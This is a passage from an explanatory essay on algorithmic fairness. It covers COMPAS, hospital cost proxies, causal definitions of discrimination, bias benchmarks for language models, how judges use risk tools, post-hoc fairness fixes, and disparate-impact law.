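| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the construct? | Mostly. Predictions of cost and of illness are highly correlated. |
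| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other constructs? | No. It picks up unequal access to care, and so race. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model left out? | Not equally. Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | Not always. People who have trouble getting care should need more help, but they can score lower. |
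| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Sick Black patients miss out on extra care. |

The COMPAS score does best on face and convergent validity, which are easy to check without examining how the data were produced. Agreement between measures can be misleading if they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note, for example, that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other tools that also treat arrests as crimes.

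A metric's validity is a matter of degree and depends on how the metric is used. For example, predicted cost could be a good measure for an insurer setting next year's budget.

### Fairness as a construct

Fairness is a construct, so a metric that operationalises it needs the same scrutiny as any other operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness essentially contested, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. In their view, ProPublica and Northpointe held different ideas of what fairness is, and more careful measurement cannot show which idea is right. Jacobs and Wallach worry that when experts argue about values like this in mathematical terms, the people affected find it harder to take part.

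Some understandings of fairness may have no good metric. Jacobs and Wallach cite a philosopher's list of four conceptions of equal opportunity and think that parity metrics could capture at most one or two of them.

Individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly, avoids comparing groups but needs a measure of similarity. One proposal assumes that developers can accurately calculate each candidate's "true quality" from the available data. For the hiring screener, that would mean assuming that a supervisor's rating shows who can do the job, which is still in question.

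### Race as a measurement

Group metrics also depend on how people are assigned to groups. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Hanna, Denton and colleagues criticize fairness researchers for usually treating race as a fixed attribute of a person. They argue that race is a product of history, institutions and social relations, and that official categories reflect political choices.

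The COMPAS data take defendants' race from Broward County's records, which used categories close to those of the US census but counted "Hispanic" as a race, while the census treats it as an ethnicity. One of ProPublica's reporters told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified defendants. Police may record race based on what people say about themselves, other state records or an officer's impression, and one person's recorded race can vary even within a single jurisdiction. Every comparison of Black and white defendants in the COMPAS dispute depends on these labels. The hospital study has more reliable labels because its patients reported their own race, although the researchers still had to decide how to count people who gave more than one.

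Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep recording race, because researchers could not detect unequal effects without it. They also reject a proposal to replace race with categories that an algorithm infers from patterns of segregation, because race has real social effects and people would interpret the new categories as race anyway. They ask researchers to explain which aspect of race they are measuring and why. For instance, if the concern is how a police officer treats people, the officer's perception of their race may matter more than how they identify themselves.

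### Can anyone change only race?

Some researchers define fairness causally, hoping to avoid the conflicts between statistical metrics. They consider a decision discriminatory if changing only the person's race or sex would have changed the decision.

A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants were admitted. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. A causal modeller draws a direct arrow from sex to admission, which represents discrimination by the university, and a path from sex through choice of department to admission. To estimate the direct arrow's effect, the modeller imagines changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department the same. This requires modularity, the assumption that one causal link can be changed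 without altering the others.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that some apparent effects of sex and race are part of what sex and race are. It compares them to being Catholic. Attending Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is, not separate effects of being Catholic. The paper calls such relations constitutive. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but a Catholicism with no Mass and no Pope would be a different religion, with different effects on people's lives. In the same way, the paper argues, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If so, there is no clear boundary between sex and choice of department, and "changing only sex" is not a coherent operation.

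Their argument also applies to statistical adjustment. Chouldechova adjusted for criminal history and other factors, which narrowed the racial gap in COMPAS flags. This adjustment treats a criminal record as separate from race. Someone who thinks heavier policing is part of what it means to be Black in the US might consider the unadjusted gap more relevant.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends causal models. Its example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. One model of the bird's behaviour can refer to red and blue, and a more detailed one to crimson, scarlet and cyan. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, but this violates modularity only if both variables are in the same model. The paper treats race as a general description of more detailed facts, such as appearance, ancestry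 and social position. Changing a person's race then means changing enough of these facts, which doesn't violate modularity if race and the detailed facts are in separate models.

In a famous experiment, employers received résumés with either Black-sounding or white-sounding names, and the white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. This result can be read causally even if names are part of what constitutes race, since changing them can still reveal an effect of race. Earlier defenders of causal models had proposed studying the perception of race, or signals of it such as names. Mossé and colleagues reply that perceptions of race are just as entangled with perceptions of names and education, and that to treat all these things as mere signals is to reject the social account of race without answering it.

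This approach works only if different specific ways of changing race have roughly the same effect. Whether they do is an empirical question. Replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically Black university, on a résumé may affect callbacks differently from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal".

Someone also has to decide which facts should change along with race or sex. In a 2020 case before the US Supreme Court, an employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides thought they were changing only the employee's sex.

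Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice involves a value judgement. Their reply answers the charge of incoherence, but a causal metric alone still cannot define discrimination. The criticism matters less for selection rates and error rates, because calculating them requires race labels but not imagining someone as a different race.

### Bias benchmarks for language models

Developers of language models often test for bias with a benchmark, which is a standard set of prompts with a scoring rule. Google and Anthropic both used one called BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) also used bias benchmarks, but acknowledged that such benchmarks had not always matched potential real-world harms.

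In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores predict a model's behaviour in realistic use. They adapted existing benchmarks that link gender with occupation. One gives the model a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and checks whether it correctly identifies "she" as the physician. They then asked the same models to write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners about people in 40 occupations.

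The study used three metrics of gender bias, based on the probabilities m and f that a model writes about a man or a woman in a given occupation. Skew is the average of m − f across occupations, neutrality is the average of |m − f|, and the stereotype score is the average probability of the stereotypical gender minus that of the other. Zero on any metric means no bias by that measure. Half the occupations had mostly male workers and half mostly female. A model that always followed the stereotype would therefore have a skew of 0 but score 1 on the other two metrics, while a model that made everyone male would have a stereotype score of 0 but score 1 on the others.

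Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one appeared least biased on all three benchmark tests. In the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results for four Google models were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a developer could not simply replace the benchmark tests with one such task, such as bedtime stories.

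The study shows that a developer who cites a benchmark score as evidence of fairness in use needs to demonstrate the connection. The same is true of other test scores, such as the success rates of attacks on a model. The study covered seven models that are now old, one type of bias and prompts that the researchers wrote, so it does not show that every benchmark fails for current models.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. They recommend four stages, which they illustrate with text that demeans social groups:

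- The background concept includes everything people might mean by demeaning text.
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition, such as a list of language patterns that includes comparing a group to animals or a disease.
- The measurement instruments are the means of finding those patterns, such as instructions for human annotators.
- The measurements are the resulting counts.

If the list of patterns omits common slurs, the definition is at fault, and better annotators could not fix it. Wallach and colleagues want to separate arguments about definitions from arguments about instruments so that people without technical training, including members of the groups concerned, can join the arguments about definitions. They add that developers must recheck validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) extends this approach to language models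 that grade other models' output, since they are also measuring instruments.

### Better metrics or fewer

One objection is that these are reasons to improve metrics rather than give them up, and the health case supports it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing one metric with others. The manufacturer then confirmed it in data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Training the tool to predict a combination of health and cost reduced that excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Later researchers have tried to make such checks routine. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least distorted of three possible outcomes from the records of only 1,024 patients.

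Human judgement did not solve the problem either. Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, and 19.2 percent of those enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 percent. The doctors had seen information from the tool, so these results do not show how they would have chosen without it, but they give no reason to think that dropping the metric would have been enough.

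The repair was possible because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with costs. Even these are imperfect, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Courts have no comparable record of undetected crimes, and a welfare office learns about fraud mainly in the cases it investigates. Without an independent measure, developers may know that a proxy is distorted but not by how much.

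The people involved in the health case also broadly agreed that the programme should help patients with the greatest needs, but there is no such agreement about bail. Even if a court had a perfect record of every crime, ProPublica and Northpointe could disagree about which errors matter if the groups' base rates differed.

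## What is lost when the social setting is left out

Many courts and colleges use scores as advice to someone who makes the final decision, as the hospital did for most of its patients. A fairness metric calculated on the scores measures one step in a longer process, and other people control the remaining steps.

### The argument from abstraction

Programmers routinely describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore both its inner workings and its surroundings. They call this abstraction, and large software projects would be unmanageable without it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness researchers abstract away too much. Their argument has three steps:

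1. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice.
2. Researchers calculate fairness metrics on a technical part of such a system, usually a model with its inputs and outputs.
3. A guarantee about the part does not carry over to the whole unless someone also accounts for how the other parts behave.

The third step is hard to dispute because it is largely arithmetic. The first is more contentious because Selbst and colleagues also say it is a category error to call a tool fair apart from its social context. But people reasonably blame tools, such as the health-cost algorithm that predicted the wrong outcome. One can accept that a tool may be a source of unfairness and still deny that a metric calculated on the tool can show that the whole system is fair.

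How much a metric can detect depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. In what Selbst and colleagues call the algorithmic frame, the analyst asks only how well a model predicts the labels in its data, and fairness cannot be defined. In the data frame, which most technical work on fairness uses, the analyst also examines the inputs and labels themselves, and so can compare groups or ask whether a label is distorted. The socio-technical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the model's output. In a bail hearing, for example, the model produces a risk score, but people judge the court by its decisions to release defendants, set bail amounts or detain them.

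### Equal flags and unequal detention

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that follow from drawing a system's boundary badly. One, the framing trap, is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Suppose a pretrial tool flags 300 of 1,000 defendants as high risk in each of two groups, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly. Judges see the flags but make the final decisions. They release 20 percent of the flagged defendants in group A and 5 percent in group B. Among defendants without a flag, they detain 2 percent in group A and 8 percent in group B. In total, they detain 254 defendants in group A and 341 in group B.

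| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged and detained | 240 | 285 |
| Not flagged but detained | 14 | 56 |
| Total detained | 254 | 341 |
| Detention rate | 25.4% | 34.1% |

If f is the share of a group that the tool flags, a the share of flagged defendants whom judges detain, and b the share of unflagged defendants whom they detain, then

detention rate = fa + (1 − f)b.

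Demographic parity makes the flag rate f equal across the groups but does not constrain a or b. The vendor could truthfully advertise equal flag rates to a court that detains 87 more people per thousand in one group than in the other.

The gap alone does not prove that the judges are biased. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that judges can consider relevant facts missing from the data, such as signs of remorse, but may also be swayed by irrelevant things, such as a defendant's demeanour or their own tiredness. The tool's parity does not show which of these happened.

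### How judges use risk scores

In their review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk tools and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Simulations had predicted much larger effects. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports one in which the jail population would fall by 42 percent with no increase in missed court dates, but only if judges followed the algorithm's release recommendations.

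Kentucky introduced a pretrial tool as a bail reform. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges ignored the tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases did not rise.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. There was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges were more lenient towards young defendants, who would have received longer sentences under strict use of the tool, so their discretion prevented one of the tool's harms as well as some of its benefits. But judges also gave lenient sentences to high-scoring white defendants more often than to Black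 defendants with the same score, and racial disparities rose in the courts where the tool seemed to have most influence. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), judges also came to rely on the tool less over time, so an evaluation from the first year could have misled the state about later years.

Requiring judges to follow the algorithm would not clearly be better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, most of them no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In child welfare, there is some evidence that caseworkers' overrides reduce racial disparities. Overrides can therefore widen or narrow a gap between groups, and nobody can tell which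 from the tool's metrics alone.

### Portability, ripple effects and solutionism

Three of the other traps concern where a tool goes, what it changes and whether anyone needed it. (The remaining one, formalism, is about whether mathematics can express the meaning of fairness at all.)

Programmers value code that works anywhere, and fairness researchers have likewise written modules meant to make any classifier fair. The portability trap is to assume that such a module will work equally well in a new setting. Each module depends on assumptions, for example that the data closely reflect the facts that matter, or that the groups are alike in the relevant respect. An assumption that holds for job applicants may fail for defendants. Even within one state, a single tool can be used in courts with very different practices. Before a reform law in Kentucky, rural defendants were about 8 percentage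 points more likely to be detained before trial than those in cities and suburbs.

The ripple effect trap is the failure to anticipate how a tool will change the behaviour and values of the people around it. Liu and colleagues' lending model included one later effect, on borrowers' credit scores, but a tool can also change the decision-maker. Albright, an economist, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame for it. As McKay (2025) stresses in *Who decides?*, adding the recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same, so no test of the predictions could have detected this effect.

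Local politics can also affect how judges use algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A parity figure measured during election season might therefore not hold a few months later.

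Risk scores may also change which purposes of punishment judges prioritise. Selbst and colleagues note that criminal lawyers recognise at least seven, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A score that predicts reoffending bears mainly on one of them, confining dangerous people, and judges may come to give that purpose more weight because it is quantified.

Solutionism is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. Developers who start with a tool and gradually take in more of its context never have a reason to ask whether they should have built it. A state that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence by default, without scoring anyone. Selbst and colleagues want researchers to compare a proposed tool with policies like this and with the courts' existing practice. The tool can do better than existing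 practice, since unaided judges are also biased. Designers do not always have the choice, because legislatures sometimes require a tool, as Pennsylvania did for sentencing.

### Misabstraction in a Dutch tender

Every model leaves things out, so critics need a way to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) defines a misabstraction as a representation that omits critical contextual information and causes problems when people use it in the original setting. Designers take a problem out of its context to make it manageable, then put their solution back into that context, where the details they left out still apply.

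They tested the idea on documents that the Dutch public employment service, UWV, had issued to invite bids for software matching jobseekers to work. They looked for omissions at four levels:

- Algorithmic: the tender set no minimum standard of performance and did not require results for separate groups of jobseekers.
- Operational: caseworkers could send the supplier feedback about matches, but it was unclear whether they would be able to find out why the software had made them.
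- Organisational: the tender included no way for jobseekers to complain about the system.
- Institutional: it cited data protection law but not discrimination law.

Leaving something out at one level can cause harm at another. If caseworkers cannot interpret the matches, they send no useful feedback, and the supplier may assume from their silence that the software works.

Selbst and colleagues mostly address researchers who choose a model's boundaries. De Troya and colleagues put more weight on the political conditions in which those choices are made. Whoever has the power to set the agenda decides what a specification leaves out, often without noticing, and jobseekers did not help write this one. The tender covered security and privacy in detail, so its writers could specify social requirements. De Troya and colleagues suggest that staff may have avoided the subject of discrimination for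 fear of blame, but they have no direct evidence.

Nobody had yet built the software, so the study identifies risks rather than actual harm. UWV may also have had a complaints procedure that the tender did not mention. The method gives an analyst no way to determine in advance which facts are critical. In this case, the list of critical facts came from known problems with similar systems, and an analyst would have less to draw on for a new kind of system.

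### "Fairness theatre" at a Canadian college

Buyers who discover after signing a contract that the social setting was left out may be able to change very little. Many colleges buy early warning systems, which predict which students will fail to complete their programmes so that advisers can contact them. The vendor usually controls the model, so a college that finds a disparity can adjust only its predictions.

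In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such after-the-fact fixes using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica of the same general type and treated it as sealed. They trained it on half the records, used a quarter to adjust the predictions and set up the fixes, and tested the results on the remaining 42,138. The table compares domestic and international students. A "missed" student is one the system wrongly predicted would succeed, so no adviser gets in touch.

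| Fix | Domestic students flagged | International students flagged | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| One retuned cut-off for everyone (GetFair) | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% |
| A separate adjustment for each group (decoupled classifiers) | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| Relabelling borderline cases (reject option) | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% |
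| Flipping predictions with high bias scores (MBS) | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% |
| Correcting individual predictions (bias mitigation) | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% |
| Cut-offs chosen to equalise rates (GBCP) | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% |

Only GBCP brought the flag rates close together, and it did so by flagging more than half of all students. The researchers estimate that advisers can handle 8 to 25 percent. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The advising office could not act on such a list, even though the metric looks good.

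Reject option and bias mitigation were meant to narrow the gap between how often the model predicted success for international students and for other students, but they widened it. Both methods treated the smaller group as disadvantaged and gave it more predictions of success. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. All 706 predictions that bias mitigation changed were for international students, and struggling students among them became much less likely to get help.

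McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for fixes that improve the figures on a college's dashboard while the errors that affect students persist or get worse. Their clearest example is MBS applied to gender. Among students who went on to succeed, the gap between women and men in the rate of correct predictions shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. MBS narrowed the gap by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling women whom the system missed rose from 56 to 84 percent, and the share of struggling men rose from 41 to 73 percent.

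The rule that equated small groups with disadvantage was part of the researchers' implementation. When they instead favoured the group with the lower predicted success rate, reject option cut the gap from 16 points to under 9, although it also missed more struggling domestic students. They did not test a case in which the college could retrain the model, so they cannot tell how much of the trouble came from the vendor's control and how much from the impossibility theorems, which apply whoever owns the model. The study covers one college, and no adviser worked from the altered lists. It does show that a college could report near-perfect equality on a standard metric while its system missed many more of the students it was bought to find.

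### How far the frame can widen

One reply is to include the human decision in the model. In the invented court, an analyst who knew the judges' habits could have the tool flag only 200 people in group B. Judges would detain 190 of them and 64 of the other 800, for a total of 254, the same as in group A. The court's detentions would then satisfy demographic parity, although the tool's flags would not.

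This works only if the judges' habits stay the same. The 100 people who are no longer flagged are probably riskier than the other unflagged defendants, and judges might notice. If judges detained half of those 100, the total for group B would be 296 and the gap would return.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for a fairness guarantee that holds whichever recommendations a person follows. Suppose a loan officer approves 60 percent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 40 percent in another. An algorithm that approves 70 percent in both groups is fair by itself, but if the officer follows it only for the first group, the gap grows from 20 points to 30. An algorithm that approves 50 percent in both groups can't widen the gap, which stays at 20 points if the officer ignores the algorithm, falls to 10 if the officer follows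 it for one group, and disappears if the officer follows it for both.

Ge and colleagues prove, more generally, that an algorithm is safe in this sense exactly when it meets two conditions. Its gap must be no larger than the human's. And for every type of applicant, its approval rate must be at least as high as the human's in the worse-off group and no higher than the human's in the better-off group.

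The guarantee means that the algorithm can never recommend more approvals for any type of applicant in the better-off group, even where the officer is wrongly turning down people who would repay. If the human's decisions are already perfectly fair by this metric, the only safe algorithm is one that copies them. Ge and colleagues also show that it can be impossible for an algorithm to be at once fair by itself, safe under selective use and more accurate than the human, though dropping the first requirement makes the other two easier to meet. In simulations with Virginia sentencing data, their method did well on accuracy and fairness across 170 judges with very different habits. But the theorem assumes that a judge who ignores the tool decides as she would without it, which may be false if the tool has changed how she sees her job.

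The frame could widen further to include police, prosecutors and the poverty that makes some defendants miss court dates, but each addition means estimating more behaviour. Selbst and colleagues concede that including everyone would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and they warn that when information is missing, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. They recommend including at least one social element alongside the technical one, and stating clearly which parts of the system a guarantee covers.

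Courts also have a simpler option, which is to measure detention rates by group. This requires no theory of how judges think, and the rates include the effect of every decision in which a judge overrides the software. Past rates don't guarantee future ones, but they are better evidence of whether a court treats groups equally than a proof about its software.

### What formal work can still contribute

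Critics of abstraction depend on counting, which is itself a formal method. McConvey and colleagues used error rates to show problems with fixes that had equalised other rates. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) defend this kind of work in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, while accepting much of the criticism. They reject the idea that computing can solve injustice by itself, and describe four roles for it that are more modest.

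Computing can diagnose a problem. When researchers showed that commercial face analysis software worked worse for women and people with darker skin, Microsoft and IBM reported improvements, and further research and advocacy led some governments to restrict the technology. Abebe and colleagues warn that a diagnostic measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target, citing the four-fifths rule as an example.

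Computing also forces people to state their aims exactly, which gives opponents something definite to challenge. At a bail hearing, the legally relevant risks are that a defendant will flee or hurt someone. Many tools instead predict any missed court date, including those caused by a lack of transport or confusion about the time. Opponents can challenge that choice when it is written into a model, whereas a judge's private idea of risk may never become known. However, a college that cannot inspect its vendor's model does not get this benefit.

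A third role is to show what technology cannot do, as the impossibility theorems do. The risk is that people hear "this tool does not work" as a request for a better tool. Abebe and colleagues cite the activist Nabil Hassein, who observed that making face recognition equally accurate for all races is a different project from limiting how police use it. An accurate system could still make oppressive policing more effective.

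A dispute about software can draw attention to an older problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about poverty, but Abebe and colleagues think it reached more readers because it approached the subject through algorithms. But this focus can also narrow the debate to the software. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), who reviewed 310 articles in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, also warn against the opposite mistake of proposing social remedies that do not fit the technology, such as a ban on recording the race data that fairness metrics need.

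## Fairness as procedure, as context and as political dispute

A court's detention rates for each racial group reflect every decision its judges make, but they do not show why the judges detained anyone. Selbst and colleagues think such reasons are part of what fairness means. The remaining trap they describe, formalism, is the assumption that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a concept like fairness. They object that fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable. Each claim supports a different argument against metrics, and some of these arguments are stronger than others.

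### The reason for a decision

An employer who fires a woman because of her sex breaks the law, but the same employer may lawfully fire her for stealing, even though the outcome is identical. According to Selbst and colleagues, the biggest difference between the law and fairness metrics is that legality depends mainly on how someone reached a decision, while the metrics mainly measure results.

A company could accept 80 percent of men based on the strength of their applications and 80 percent of women by drawing lots. Mulligan and colleagues use a similar case to show that demographic parity, or equal selection rates, can hold while women face an arbitrary rule that men do not. US law calls this disparate treatment, meaning different treatment because of a protected characteristic such as sex. The selection rates would be the same if the company drew lots for everyone, which some philosophers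 regard as a fair procedure.

Procedure also includes the chance to see the evidence and answer it, which US constitutional law and European data protection law both protect in some decisions. Mulligan and colleagues cite research by Lee and Baykal in which people did not always prefer the mathematically fairest division of goods to one they had negotiated. One explanation is that people are bad at expressing their preferences in numbers, a problem that a better questionnaire might fix. The other is that negotiating makes a result seem fairer. Only the second explanation supports the view that fairness depends on procedure.

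*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 reviews of software engineering research. All 45 defined fairness by the distribution of results, and 19 also defined it by procedure, or how decisions are made.

Parts of a procedure can be formalised too. A program can check that a screener applied the same cut-off to everybody and that every rejected applicant received a notice, but it cannot establish that the stated reason for a rejection was the real one or that anyone read the appeals. The argument from procedure therefore succeeds against defining fairness by outcome metrics. It is weaker against using them as evidence, because employers rarely write down an unlawful reason for rejecting someone, and a pattern of outcomes may be the only sign of one.

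### The three steps of a disparate impact case

In the 2022 version of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen show how much judgement each of the three steps of disparate impact law involves. That judgement makes this part of discrimination law hard to replace with a metric, even though it does not require proof of a bad motive.

The complaining party begins by showing that a particular practice causes a disparity, which requires choosing a population for comparison. Watkins, McKenna and Chen imagine a fire service that recruits from all of New York City for jobs in Brooklyn. If a group makes up 30 percent of Brooklyn's adults but 20 percent of the city's, a workforce that is 20 percent from that group shows a disparity when compared with Brooklyn but not when compared with the city. Some lawsuits have failed because the complaining party chose too broad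 a population. The parties also need a statistical test, and the accepted tests occasionally give conflicting results.

The four-fifths rule is a poor substitute for a test of statistical significance. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. If it hires 500 of 1,000 men and 410 of 1,000 women, the ratio of 0.82 passes, although chance would almost never produce such a gap.

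An employer that loses this step can still justify the practice. Women might pass the fire service's strength test at half the rate of men, but the service could win if firefighters need that much strength. At the third step, which concerns alternatives, the service could lose if it refused to adopt a hose-handling test that would predict performance equally well and exclude fewer women. If it adopted the new test, someone would have to analyse that test in the same way.

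Failing the four-fifths rule therefore starts an inquiry, but there can also be an inquiry after a pass. Several software packages obscured this. Watkins, McKenna and Chen found that one package, Aequitas, applied the same threshold to false positive rates and included the claim that a system within the permitted range "will pass" its audit. Another, Audit-AI, presented 0.8 as a legal requirement enforced by the EEOC. Fairlearn had no suggested threshold, but at least one data scientist who looked for one there then took 0.8 from IBM's toolkit.

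A legal threshold can be legitimate when someone with authority adopts it for a stated purpose. Speed limits and voting ages are examples, and few people would say they misrepresent road safety or maturity. A legislature that sets a speed limit makes crossing it the offence. Congress, however, did not define disparate impact as a ratio below 0.8. Agencies chose that number as a rule for deciding what to investigate, and they allowed exceptions in both directions. A programmer is therefore not justified in using it as a verdict on whether disparate impact has occurred.

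### What a distinction means

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, whom Selbst and colleagues cite, argues that people who object to discrimination mean wrongful discrimination. Everybody draws distinctions between people, and only cultural context can show which distinctions are wrong. A state that refuses driving licences to people under 16 puts them at a disadvantage but does not demean them. A law that sent Black passengers to the back of the bus would have been wrong even if the seats there were just as good.

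An impact ratio would have the same value for Black and white applicants as for left-handed and right-handed ones if the selection rates were the same. The ratio depends on which outcome someone has classed as good. Suppose a system selects 10 percent of one group and 5 percent of another. If selection means a job offer, the ratio is 0.5. If it means a fraud investigation, the good outcome is not being investigated, which happens to 90 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the second, so the ratio is about 0.95.

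Hellman's point does not make metrics useless, because context can enter before the calculation. Someone who knows the society chooses the groups to compare and the outcome that counts as good, and the arithmetic follows. People do use metrics this way, but those choices determine what the result means, and they often get much less scrutiny than the calculation.

European equality law leaves more of these choices to judges. It prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without a proportionate justification. Courts decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a gap matters. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) call this approach "contextual equality" and find it incompatible with the fixed statistical tests in fairness software. They also describe it as often intuitive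 and ambiguous, so a company may struggle to predict what a court will accept.

Their remedy is conditional demographic disparity, a standard piece of evidence that judges could interpret. A group's demographic disparity is its share of the people rejected minus its share of the people accepted. The conditional version calculates this disparity within each category of a relevant factor, such as the job applied for, and then combines the results.

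| | Men applied | Men hired | Women applied | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Support | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 100 | 18 |

Women are 59 percent of the people rejected and 30 percent of the people hired, a disparity of 29 percentage points. But the conditional disparity is zero, because women are 20 percent of both groups within sales and 80 percent of both within support.

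If so few women applied for sales because they preferred support work, the comparison within jobs may be the fair one, but if recruiters steered them away from sales, that comparison hides the discrimination. The formula gives zero in both cases, so a court still has to decide whether to condition on the job.

Later work has made the measure more flexible without removing this decision. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, trained several models under fairness constraints and tentatively concluded that their legality would depend on the case and the justification offered. Calegari, in *AI Fairness Compliance*, extends the measure to numerical scores by treating each possible cut-off as a separate yes-or-no rule. She warns that anyone who tests every combination of group and factor will almost certainly find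 a violation by chance, so she averages across categories. However, in an average, an advantage for women in one job can cancel out a disadvantage in another. Calegari leaves the verdict to legal experts.

### Essentially contested concepts

Even a judge who knows the whole context needs an idea of what fairness requires. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, including art and democracy, are essentially contested, meaning that people can reasonably keep disputing their proper use without argument or evidence settling it. People use these concepts to express approval, weigh their several parts differently, and can revise them as circumstances change. Gallie added that the rivals must appeal to a common example or tradition, because otherwise they are using one word for two things rather than disagreeing.

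Mulligan and colleagues find that some disagreements about fair software arise largely because people use the word "fair" differently. Computer scientists may mean an allocation with certain mathematical properties, while lawyers may mean a hearing with certain safeguards, and much of their disagreement disappears once they notice this. Other disagreements, such as the one between ProPublica and Northpointe, remain after the terms are clarified. Mulligan and colleagues therefore offer questions instead of a definition, to expose disagreements rather than end them. These include whom fairness should protect, from what, and on which theory.

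### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Clarification does not resolve some disagreements, as US policy since 2025 illustrates. An April 2025 executive order aimed to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In February 2026 its chair asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the agency's interpretation of the law was constitutional.

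The Office's opinion in June rejected the Uniform Guidelines and also proposed a stricter reading of the three steps:

- The complaining party must prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and cannot rely on wider social conditions, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains.
- The employer needs to show only that the practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, according to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026). Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job related unless someone showed otherwise.
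- The complaining party must identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well, taking cost and ease of administration into account.

On this reading the fire service could defend its strength test more easily, although the pass rates would be exactly the same.

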